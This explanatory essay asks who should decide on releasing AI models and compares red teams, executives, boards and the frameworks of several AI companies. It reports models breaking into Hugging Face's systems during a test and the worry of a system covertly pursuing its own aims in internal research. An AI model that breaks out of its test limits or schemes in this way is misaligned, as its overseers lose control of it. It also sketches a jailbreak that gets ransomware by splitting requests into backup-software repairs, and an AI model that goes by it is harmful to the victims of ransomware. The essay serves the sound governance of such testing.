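# Should the people who attack an AI model also decide whether it is released?

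## Who attacks, who advises and who decides

A red team is a group of people who attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it can fail or be misused. Companies that build large AI models employ red teams, and hire outside ones, to attack a new model before it goes into use. Someone must then make the release decision, which is whether to let the public or the company's own staff use the model. The decider is the person or body with the final say. People disagree about whether the red team should be the decider or have any share in the decision.

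Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, trace red teaming to the military and computer security. The US standards agency, NIST, defines a *red team* in its glossary of security terms as a group that imitates a likely attacker to demonstrate what an attack would do and which defences work. AI companies broadened the term. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 that looked for offensive or false output as well as security holes. By 2022 OpenAI had experts attacking its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic had crowdworkers attacking its language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines a red team broadly, as evaluators who search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse".

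### What a red team hands over

Most red-teaming consists of writing a prompt, reading the model's reply and adapting the next prompt to it. Some teams also attack the system around the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own red-teaming, describes imitating real attacks on the whole product.

Heron is an invented model, a general assistant that is especially good at writing code and finished training last week. It refuses a plain request for ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A red-teamer discovers that Heron will write the same program in pieces if each request looks like a repair to backup software. She submits a finding, which is a report that describes a way the model fails, the evidence for it and its severity.

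*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which presents a platform for automated attacks, lists what such a record can hold: the prompt that worked best and the model's reply, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied, the method of attack, a link to the whole conversation, and a severity rating on a five-step scale from Critical down to Info. The platform works out severity from the compliance score and the category of harm. Neither measures how many people would try the attack or how much damage they would do with the result. A "High" rating on the ransomware finding is a good reason to look closely at Heron, but it leaves most of the release question open.

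The team also has to state how sure it is. If the red-teamer gets her ransomware in seven out of ten fresh attempts, Heron can clearly write it. A clean result is harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that zero harmful answers to 520 test prompts are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 174. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. The same test detects common failures well, since a model that fails once in a hundred prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of passing them all.

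One skilled attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine tests. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and an acceptable one only one time in ten. If one such campaign doesn't break the model, that result is as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on a fixed list of prompts, when the failure rate in question is one in a thousand. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the last. A red team that counted every prompt separately would badly overstate its certainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results also vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

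Whoever decides on a release must often act on a hedged conclusion. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level of cyber capability for its upcoming model Astra. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and build working exploits for many hardened real-world systems with no human help. In a June 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), Anthropic called one of its conclusions about Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

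### Five jobs

Taking Heron from training to release involves five jobs: building, attacking, fixing, recommending and deciding. The builders train it and the red team attacks it. Engineers then fix what they can, perhaps by training Heron to recognize a suspicious pattern across several messages or by putting a separate filter in front of it. The red team attacks again to check the fixes. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, rerunning the jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) from earlier rounds and launching new automated attacks.

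Repairs are rarely complete. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but other safeguards still have to catch the rest. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes an ordinary software bug.

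Suppose that after the repair to Heron, the backup-software trick still works once in fifty tries. The company's head of safety gathers the findings, the state of the repairs and the business case, and recommends giving Heron to 200 vetted companies now and waiting three months before opening it to everyone. The chief executive decides, and can do more than approve or reject the release. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026), which discusses red teams that test a board's AI strategy rather than a model, lists approval, approval with conditions, deferral, redesign and rejection.

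If the chief executive approves the release while the trick still works once in fifty tries, that approval is also a risk acceptance, which is a named person's formal decision to go ahead despite a known remaining risk. Government computing has long had a procedure for this. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) requires a senior official to determine whether the risk of operating a system is acceptable. NIST's *authorizing official* entry defines that official as someone who formally assumes responsibility for operating the system. The matching security control, which the reference site CSF Tools reproduces as *CA-6*, has senior officials "explicitly accept the risk". If Heron's ransomware later turns up in a hospital, the record will show who accepted the risk and can be asked about it.

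Kaur's arithmetic also shows why deciding is a different kind of work from attacking. Under Kaur's rule, before Heron is released, a clean test has to shrink the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of L × O, where O is the odds before the test and L is the harm of releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm of a needless delay. If L is 100 and the odds start even, they must fall a hundredfold. It takes 915 clean answers to do this when distinguishing a model that fails once in a hundred prompts from one that fails half as often. At one failure in a thousand it takes 9,204, and at one in ten thousand, 92,097.

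A red team can estimate failure rates by attacking a model, but its attacks can't determine L, which is a judgment about how much possible harm to strangers is worth accepting to avoid a delay. A red team that writes "safe enough to release" has chosen a value for L, perhaps without noticing.

### When one person does two jobs

In a small company the same people may do several of these jobs, and each combination would change Heron's story. If the builders do the attacking, they know the model intimately, but they are judging their own work and may share the blind spot that let the backup-software trick through. If the red team does the fixing, the repair comes faster because nobody has to explain the problem. But the red team then tests its own repair, and can easily report "once in fifty" as "resolved".

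Letting a red team also recommend whether to release a model is a smaller step than it looks. Sinha and colleagues already expect the team to demonstrate a weakness and argue fairly for the risk it poses, while the host organisation works with the team on the remedy. But a recommendation on Heron also has to weigh what customers gain from it, which the red team has had no reason to study. A team member who wants a delay may also be tempted to rate a finding as more severe than it is.

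If the red-teamer also decides whether to release the model, no information is lost between the person who saw the ransomware appear and the person who acts on it. This is the main attraction of the arrangement. But she now has to set L herself and answer for a late launch as well as a dangerous one. Her own severity grades will limit her choices about release, so she has a reason to grade the finding "Medium". How to protect findings from such pressures, above all through independence, is a separate subject.

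Economists have a general account of when to combine such jobs. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, ratifying it, carrying it out, and monitoring the people responsible. They argued that organisations separate ratifying and monitoring decisions from proposing and carrying them out when the managers do not bear the main financial consequences. Combining the steps is efficient in a small firm where the same few people hold the relevant knowledge and own the business.

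They were not writing about AI, and their scheme fits Heron only loosely. It would group building with fixing, and attacking with approving, because attacking most resembles what they call monitoring. The scheme therefore gives a strong reason to keep the builders from approving Heron, but hardly any reason to keep the red team from doing so. When the same people do both kinds of job, their safeguard is to have the deciders own the firm and so bear its losses. That would work poorly here, because the victims of the ransomware hold no shares in the company.

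### Four powers

If the red team "has a say" in Heron's release, it could have any of four powers. The power to report lets it put its findings in front of the decider. The power to recommend lets it propose what to do about them. The power to stop lets it block a release but not approve one. The power to approve lets it put the model into use and requires it to accept whatever risk remains.

Management consultants divide up business decisions in much the same way. *Who Has the D?* (Rogers and Blenko, 2006) describes a scheme in which some people give input, someone recommends, a few people must agree, and one person decides. Rogers and Blenko later wrote in Forbes, with a colleague, that people with input may not veto a recommendation. People who must agree can veto it, but they first look for an alternative with whoever made the recommendation. If that fails, the dispute goes to the decider.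 Taking a disagreement to a higher authority in this way is called escalation.

A red team with that sort of veto could hold Heron back only until the chief executive overruled it. A veto that nobody could overrule would give the team much more power. A company's safety framework (its published rules on the tests and safeguards a powerful model needs before use) may not specify which kind it grants.

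Montesquieu distinguishes the power to stop from the power to approve in *Spirit of Laws* (Pepperdine School of Public Policy's text). "Rejecting" is annulling what someone else has resolved. "Resolving" is giving orders on one's own authority, or amending the orders of others. A person who can only reject may also say yes, but that yes "passes for no more than a declaration" that he will not use his veto.

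If Heron's red team had only the power to block the release, it could not draw up the list of 200 companies, choose the date, or trade a weaker filter for closer monitoring. If it raised no objection, it would still not have chosen the release, and the risk acceptance would carry the chief executive's name. The team could hold back a model that was fine or fail to object to one that was not, but it could not put a dangerous model into use on its own authority. So there are more than two answers to whether attackers should also decide. They might only report what they find, also recommend a decision, have the power to block a release but not approve it, or have the power to approve it.

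### What counts as a release, and what can be undone

A real Heron would face several release decisions, and the first, internal deployment, is easy to overlook. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be used there first. If the company's programmers start using Heron the day training ends, the first release happens before the red team has reported any findings.

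Limited access comes next. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It held back general release until it had stronger safeguards, according to its later announcement of Claude Fable 5. OpenAI and Google also reserve their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. After that, a company can open the model to everyone while running it on computers it controls, or publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download.

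A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit or revoke access, update the safeguards and shut the model down, but it can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also places the critical boundary at the release of weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. If the developer repairs the model after release, the repair reaches only the users who choose to install it.

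The other forms are only partly reversible. If the company withdraws Heron from its 200 customers, they lose the model but keep whatever they made with it, including any ransomware. Internal use has the same limit. Stix and colleagues worry about a system that covertly pursues its own aims while doing the company's AI research, and switching it off would not remove the code it had already written.

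An irreversible mistake does more harm, which in Kaur's terms means a larger L and a heavier burden of evidence. Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, saying that open-weight developers should set their warning levels for dangerous capabilities more conservatively. A company could also reasonably limit its red team to reporting on the 200-customer trial, yet give it the power to stop publication of the weights.

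Four views compete over who should hold which power:

- Red teams should report what they find and other people should decide, in keeping with separation of duties, the rule that no one person or team controls every step of a sensitive process.
- Red teams should be able to stop a release, while the power to approve one stays with somebody else.
- One leader should both command the attackers and make the release decision, much as a single officer heads the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, and the military's Cyber Command.
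- The company should not have the last word on its own model, and someone outside it should.

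## Who decides on release at the AI companies

No large AI company is known to let its red team make the release decision. Companies that say who decides name the chief executive or a group of senior managers, who learn what the testers found from written reports. The companies differ more in other parts of the process, such as who turns the findings into a recommendation and who can reverse the decision.

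### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its safety framework since April 2025, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. In each, a model can reach a High level, where it makes an existing danger significantly worse, or a Critical level, where it creates a new kind of danger. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

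Staff first run automated tests on every covered model and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by expert red-teamers, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.

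For a model that crosses a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. Red-teamers supply some of the evidence for the report by attacking the safeguards. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants the group's demands to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

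"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and it also accepts any remaining risk. It can decide without the group taking part. OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster", meaning it cannot hold up a release by withholding its advice.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review leadership's decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course, such as a limited trial instead of a general release. The framework doesn't include a separate power to delay a launch, but OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could do so until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The power to delay matters because the framework doesn't require leadership to wait for the board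 before launching, and reversing a launch does little good if the company can't take back what it released.

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the cyber capability of Heron, the invented coding model, falls short of High, the framework does not require a Safeguards Report. OpenAI would then handle the ransomware finding on Heron through whatever procedures it uses for lesser harms, which the framework does not set out. Most of what an ordinary red team finds probably involves these lesser harms.

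If Heron does reach High, the Safeguards Report would have to address the backup-software trick, which still works once in fifty tries, perhaps with the argument that monitoring will catch people who keep trying. The advisory group could recommend the trial with 200 vetted companies. The chief executive could then follow that advice, or release Heron to everyone and accept the risk.

The group is not very independent of the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. If a member kept recommending against releases, leadership could simply not reappoint her when her term ended. As a modest check, OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Staff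 would therefore probably find out if the chief executive overrode the group.

Red-teamers have even less say. The framework repeatedly mentions red-teaming as a source of evidence, but it gives red-teamers no vote and no right to take a finding to the board. Like any employee, they can raise a concern if they think the company is breaking the policy. Otherwise they can only report what they find, and the decider may see only a summary of their report.

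### A second framework and an unfinished rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers a wider range of harm than the older framework, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. Ransomware from Heron could plausibly do that much damage, even if it fell far short of the older framework's definition.

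The new document hardly changes who decides. It refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of how OpenAI governs releases, and OpenAI (2026) called that framework "the foundation" of its approach when announcing the new one. The new document requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also makes the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, responsible for overseeing these risks there. It does not state whether that board could block a European release.

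OpenAI soon moved to change the 2025 framework. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In early August, the company warned that Astra might have reached Critical. On 18 August, it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used the softer word "evolve" and promised a framework that would bring together the safeguards for training and release.

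OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December 2026. When it confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 version. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains the safeguards it uses from research to release but does not replace the framework.

The delay leaves a gap in the rules for the most dangerous models. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. If a model did reach that level, the company was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, but it continued Astra work that met tougher security standards. At that point the company had said only that Astra *might*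 be Critical, and it set out stronger safeguards when it confirmed the finding. It may therefore have followed the letter of its rule, but it was still working out the requirements for a Critical model when it already had one.

As one of the August measures, OpenAI now runs automated monitors on training and testing that involve its more capable models and tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Working staff can therefore stop a running experiment, and are expected to do so if they are still in doubt. The advisory group has no equivalent power over a release, since leadership can go ahead despite the group's doubts.

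### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The rules above concern panels and executives rather than the people who do the testing. In August 2026, OpenAI and the *Financial Times* gave conflicting accounts of what had happened to the team responsible for testing.

Under the first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) published in December 2023, a Preparedness team did the testing and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version doesn't mention such a team, although OpenAI still had one. In December 2025 the company advertised for a head of preparedness. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job included running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions on its release. The May 2026 governance document still listed the head of preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it.

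In July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026) also reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace him.

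In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and other outlets repeated the story (for example Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The work reportedly went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cyber, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. But no single team had an overview of all the risks any longer, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

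OpenAI rejected the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added this reply on 18 August.

The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest, because each type of risk has its own senior person in both. They differ over whether those people still form a team, which an outsider cannot tell from an organisation chart. It would help to know whether the leads still write one joint assessment of each model or send the Safety Advisory Group separate ones, which it then has to combine.

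The risk leads report to Jain, whose job is safety and not sales, and who is senior enough to take a bad result to the company's leadership. But as head of safety, Jain is also responsible for the safeguards. If the cyber lead reports that Heron's new filter fails, that is bad news about other work Jain oversees, and Jain could soften it before the advisory group sees it. Under the 2023 arrangement, the testers reported directly to that group.

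The July merger could matter more. If it went ahead as Stan and Chen described it, the risk leads ultimately report to an executive who is also responsible for research, including building the next model. Under Fama and Jensen's scheme, builders should not approve their own work. This executive would not formally approve a release unless the chief executive delegated the decision, but would have authority over both the people who build the models and the people who judge how dangerous they are.

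### Anthropic's two signatures and its trust

The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who makes sure that the company follows the policy. The chief executive and this officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects a majority of the board.

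If two people must agree to a release, either can stop it. How much the second person adds depends on who it is. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the second role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He would know the models thoroughly and could refuse the chief executive more easily than a junior employee could. But he also had a large part in building the models, so he was not an independent check.

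The policy changed several times in 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, as a comprehensive rewrite. It introduced Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all the company's deployed models, and roadmaps with detailed safety goals. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it. Among other changes, version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

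Version 3.0 also gave the board and the trust a larger role when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, which is the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already make possible. Both must then approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance. If either refused, Anthropic could not go ahead on that reasoning and still comply with its policy.

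An extra check makes sense when a company wants to release a model because its rivals have already released something as dangerous. That argument can justify nearly any release, and the executives who want to launch are the most likely to find it convincing. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. Those are real conditions, but the framework does not require special approval from the board, so the executives who want the adjustment also judge whether they have met them.

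In April 2026, version 3.2 also let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the trust must approve them, and the company must now brief the trust regularly. The trust can reject a reviewer it considers too friendly but cannot appoint its own. Because a Risk Report covers all the deployed models, a review may not arrive in time to affect a particular launch.

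Anthropic has been fairly open about how much judgment its decisions involve. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When test results settle the matter, it makes little difference who decides. As results become more ambiguous, the outcome depends more on how much risk the decision-maker is willing to take.

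### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four companies have disclosed less about their procedures. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework relies on a safety case, a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company makes it generally available only after a corporate governance body judges the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gave three internal councils as examples of such bodies but didn't list their members.

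Microsoft's February 2025 framework is closer to OpenAI's. Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results and a written recommendation, which must include an argument that the safeguards are adequate and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A red team is poorly placed to weigh benefits against harms in this way. The officers then make the final decision, and the whole process is subject to Microsoft's ordinary internal audit and board oversight.

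Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team reviews the assessment of remaining risk and can approve the release, ask for more information or require further safeguards. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns "risk owners" to deal with particular risks but seems to leave open who gives the final approval.

In the table, "not stated" means that the framework of that date does not specify who has the job, though somebody at the company may well have it. The entries for these four companies are based on 2025 texts, and later revisions could have changed who makes the final decision.

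| Company and framework | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025, with May 2026 addition) | In-house staff; outsiders in some cases | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board |
| Anthropic (2025 procedure, with 2026 changes) | In-house teams; outside reviewers for some Risk Reports | No separate body named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve if the case rests partly on marginal risk |
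| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | In-house teams, not named | Not stated | A corporate governance body, members not named | Not stated |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | In-house teams, not named | Authors of a written recommendation, not named | Executive officers or delegates | Board oversight, with no stated right to reverse |
| Meta (February 2025) | In-house teams, not named | Not stated | A leadership team, members not named | Not stated |
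| xAI (August 2025) | In-house teams, not named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last column has the fewest entries, which is a problem for anyone relying on a check above the decider. A parent company's board can presumably overrule its managers on any decision, but without a rule that brings release decisions to the board, it may learn of a disputed launch from news reports.

### How twelve frameworks scored

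A broader comparison shows that these gaps are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies, including the six above. It used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The four groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each company and criterion, the team recorded a score, the supporting quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement.

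The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The team also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Governance had the widest gap between the median score, 20%, and this best-of-everything score, 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest one reason is that companies can copy governance arrangements from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still need inventing. If so, the low governance scores are harder to excuse, because a company can write down who may veto a release without a scientific breakthrough.

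Two of the governance results concern independence. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, scoring 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, in which a company's own auditors check whether it follows its rules. The group also assessed oversight by boards and outside auditors, and concluded that independent oversight was largely absent across the industry.

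Most of the companies' frameworks used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and the researchers often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. Some commitments had become weaker from one version to the next without a clear explanation. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, which the researchers warned could lower standards across the industry.

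Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgment, that they checked whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. A score of 0% for internal audit means that the company's framework does not commit it to any, though it may still have auditors. Anthropic's 75% reflects a well-described position and is not evidence of whether its holder has ever refused a release. The study also came out before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's May governance document, so it scored texts that those companies have since replaced or supplemented.

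## The view that red teams should report and others decide

At the large AI companies, testers report and executives decide. The best defence of this arrangement is an analogy with bookkeeping. A clerk who orders goods, records their arrival and pays the bill can invent a supplier and pay herself. If three clerks each do one of these jobs, the order, the delivery note and the invoice have to match, so a thief needs accomplices. On this view, the red team should likewise attack the model and write down what happened, and someone who took no part in the attack should weigh the report and decide whether to release the model.

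### From ledgers to computers

Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended locks that need two keys, a principle they called separation of privilege. Once different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to get in (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005).

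Taken literally, though, the two-key lock supports giving the red team one key, the power to stop a release. A team that only reports holds no key, because the chief executive can release the model without reading the report. The principle does count against letting the team hold both keys, as it would if it tested the model and also approved the release.

A rule from 1987 suits this view better. In a paper that year, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, compared military and commercial security. According to the university notes *Commercial Security*, they argued that most businesses care more about keeping their records accurate than keeping them secret. In their scheme, staff can change important records only through fixed procedures, such as the one that posts a payment. Someone must certify that each procedure does what it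 should, and that person may not run it. A programmer who could do both might approve a payment program with a flaw and then exploit it. The National Computer Security Center and the forerunner of NIST helped sponsor a workshop in response to the paper that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

Testing the ransomware filter on Heron, the invented coding model, is roughly equivalent to certifying, and releasing Heron is roughly equivalent to running. So the red-teamer who certifies the filter should not also release the model. But the rule can apply to each transaction instead of each person. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long as she never pays a voucher she prepared. Similarly, an experienced red-teamer could help decide whether to release a model she hadn't attacked.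 That would bring her expertise into the decision while largely preserving the principle.

Separation of duties is now control AC-5 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Open Security Architecture's version, *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, requires an organisation to identify which duties need separating and then set access rights to match. It largely leaves the choice of duties to the organisation, so it has no rule on whether a red team may approve releases. The closest example in its guidance is that the people who control access to a system should not also run its audits.

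Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* also warns that a breach of the rule can span several systems, so an organisation has to look at all of them together. At an AI company, a red-teamer may have no access to the tool that releases Heron. But if she writes the automated test, and a pass triggers the release, she still has the power to approve it.

### How a US agency approves a system

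US federal agencies have turned the idea into a routine. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the authorizing official, the senior official who answers for a system's risks, has to approve it before it goes into operation. The main steps are these:

1. The official chooses an assessor and decides how independent the assessor must be. A fully independent assessor has no stake in building or running the system, or in what the tests show.
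2. The assessor writes a test plan. The official approves it, including the amount of effort.
3. The assessor tests the safeguards and reports whether they work as intended. The report also recommends how to repair what doesn't.
4. The system's owner makes repairs and the assessor tests again. The new results go into the report, but the assessor leaves the original ones as they were. The owner can rebut a finding in an addendum, which doesn't change the finding.
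5. The owner sends the official the reports and a plan for the remaining repairs. The official consults the agency's senior risk executive, then approves or refuses operation in writing. An approval comes with conditions and usually an expiry date.

Suppose Heron's maker adopted this procedure, with the chief executive as the authorizing official, the builders as the owner and the red team as the assessor. The red-teamer's original result, ransomware in seven out of ten attempts, stays in the file even after the repair lowers the rate to one in fifty. The builders may attach a note arguing that few criminals would try fifty times, but they can't edit the red-teamer's number. The chief executive then approves a trial with 200 companies, which lapses after three months unless she renews it.

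NIST allows only the authorizing official to accept a risk, and the official may not delegate that responsibility. OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, may designate someone else to make the release decision.

The weak point is the first two steps. NIST's definition of independence covers the assessor's ties to the system and to the results, but the official who will decide also picks the assessor and approves the test plan. That official may well want the system to run. According to Tenable's *Security Authorization*, which reproduces the matching control, authorizing officials either oversee the budget for a system or are responsible for the work that depends on it. An impatient chief executive could weaken the assessment of Heron without changing its findings, by approving a plan with two days of testing and no coding tasks.

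Federal agencies partly remedy this by having the official consult the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, about how independent the assessor should be. At an AI company, a board committee could give this advice.

### Three lines and an audit team

Many large companies divide the work differently, using what risk managers call the three lines model. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applies it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He describes the first line as the managers who make the product and manage its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance staff who help and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, a team outside management that checks everyone else's work and reports to the board.

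Schuett finds a use for attackers in all three lines. Product managers might commission penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a system. Risk staff could supply expertise in attacking safety filters. Internal auditors could engage a red team, before or after release, to check whether the other two lines had missed any risks. The auditors' red team would differ most from what AI companies have now, because its findings would go to the board and not just to the executive who wants to launch. The findings would also help the board judge the company's own testing. If the red team got Heron to produce ransomware in an afternoon, the board would want to know why the company's testers had not done so.

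Responsibility for managing AI risk ultimately rests with a first-line executive, such as the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between executives, mainly because that can dilute it. He places a legal team in the second line if it only advises, but says it can belong to the first if it is responsible for compliance. A red team that took over release decisions would presumably move to the first line too, and the company would then need somebody else to challenge it.

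If the chief scientific officer also makes the release decision, the head of the team that built Heron approves its release, which is the combination most at odds with Fama and Jensen's scheme. The arrangement depends on risk staff, auditors and the board to make up for this weakness.

The model is popular all the same. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest research covered only internal audit. One study, a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. The audits may have made those units safer, or they may only have reassured people. Critics add that several layers of checking let everyone assume that someone else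 is in charge, and that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line shows them.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) later argued specifically for the audit team. He suggested that auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warned that senior managers can capture the auditors.

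The auditors don't need to test models themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes release gates and override controls among the things auditors could check. At Heron's maker, an auditor would ask whether the required sign-off had happened and who could bypass it. This work needs few AI specialists, and its conclusions last longer than those of a model test, which new jailbreaks soon make outdated.

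Timing is a harder problem, because Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit would happen only once every three releases. They also found little evidence that anyone yet provides this kind of assurance across a whole AI company, which fits the low scores Stelling and colleagues gave for internal audit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may change that, since companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate.

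### A separate board for internal use

An advantage of the federal procedure is that it requires approval before a system operates at all, even if only the agency's own staff will use it. By contrast, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties under AI regulation apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders, and that governments generally can't see what companies do with their models before then.

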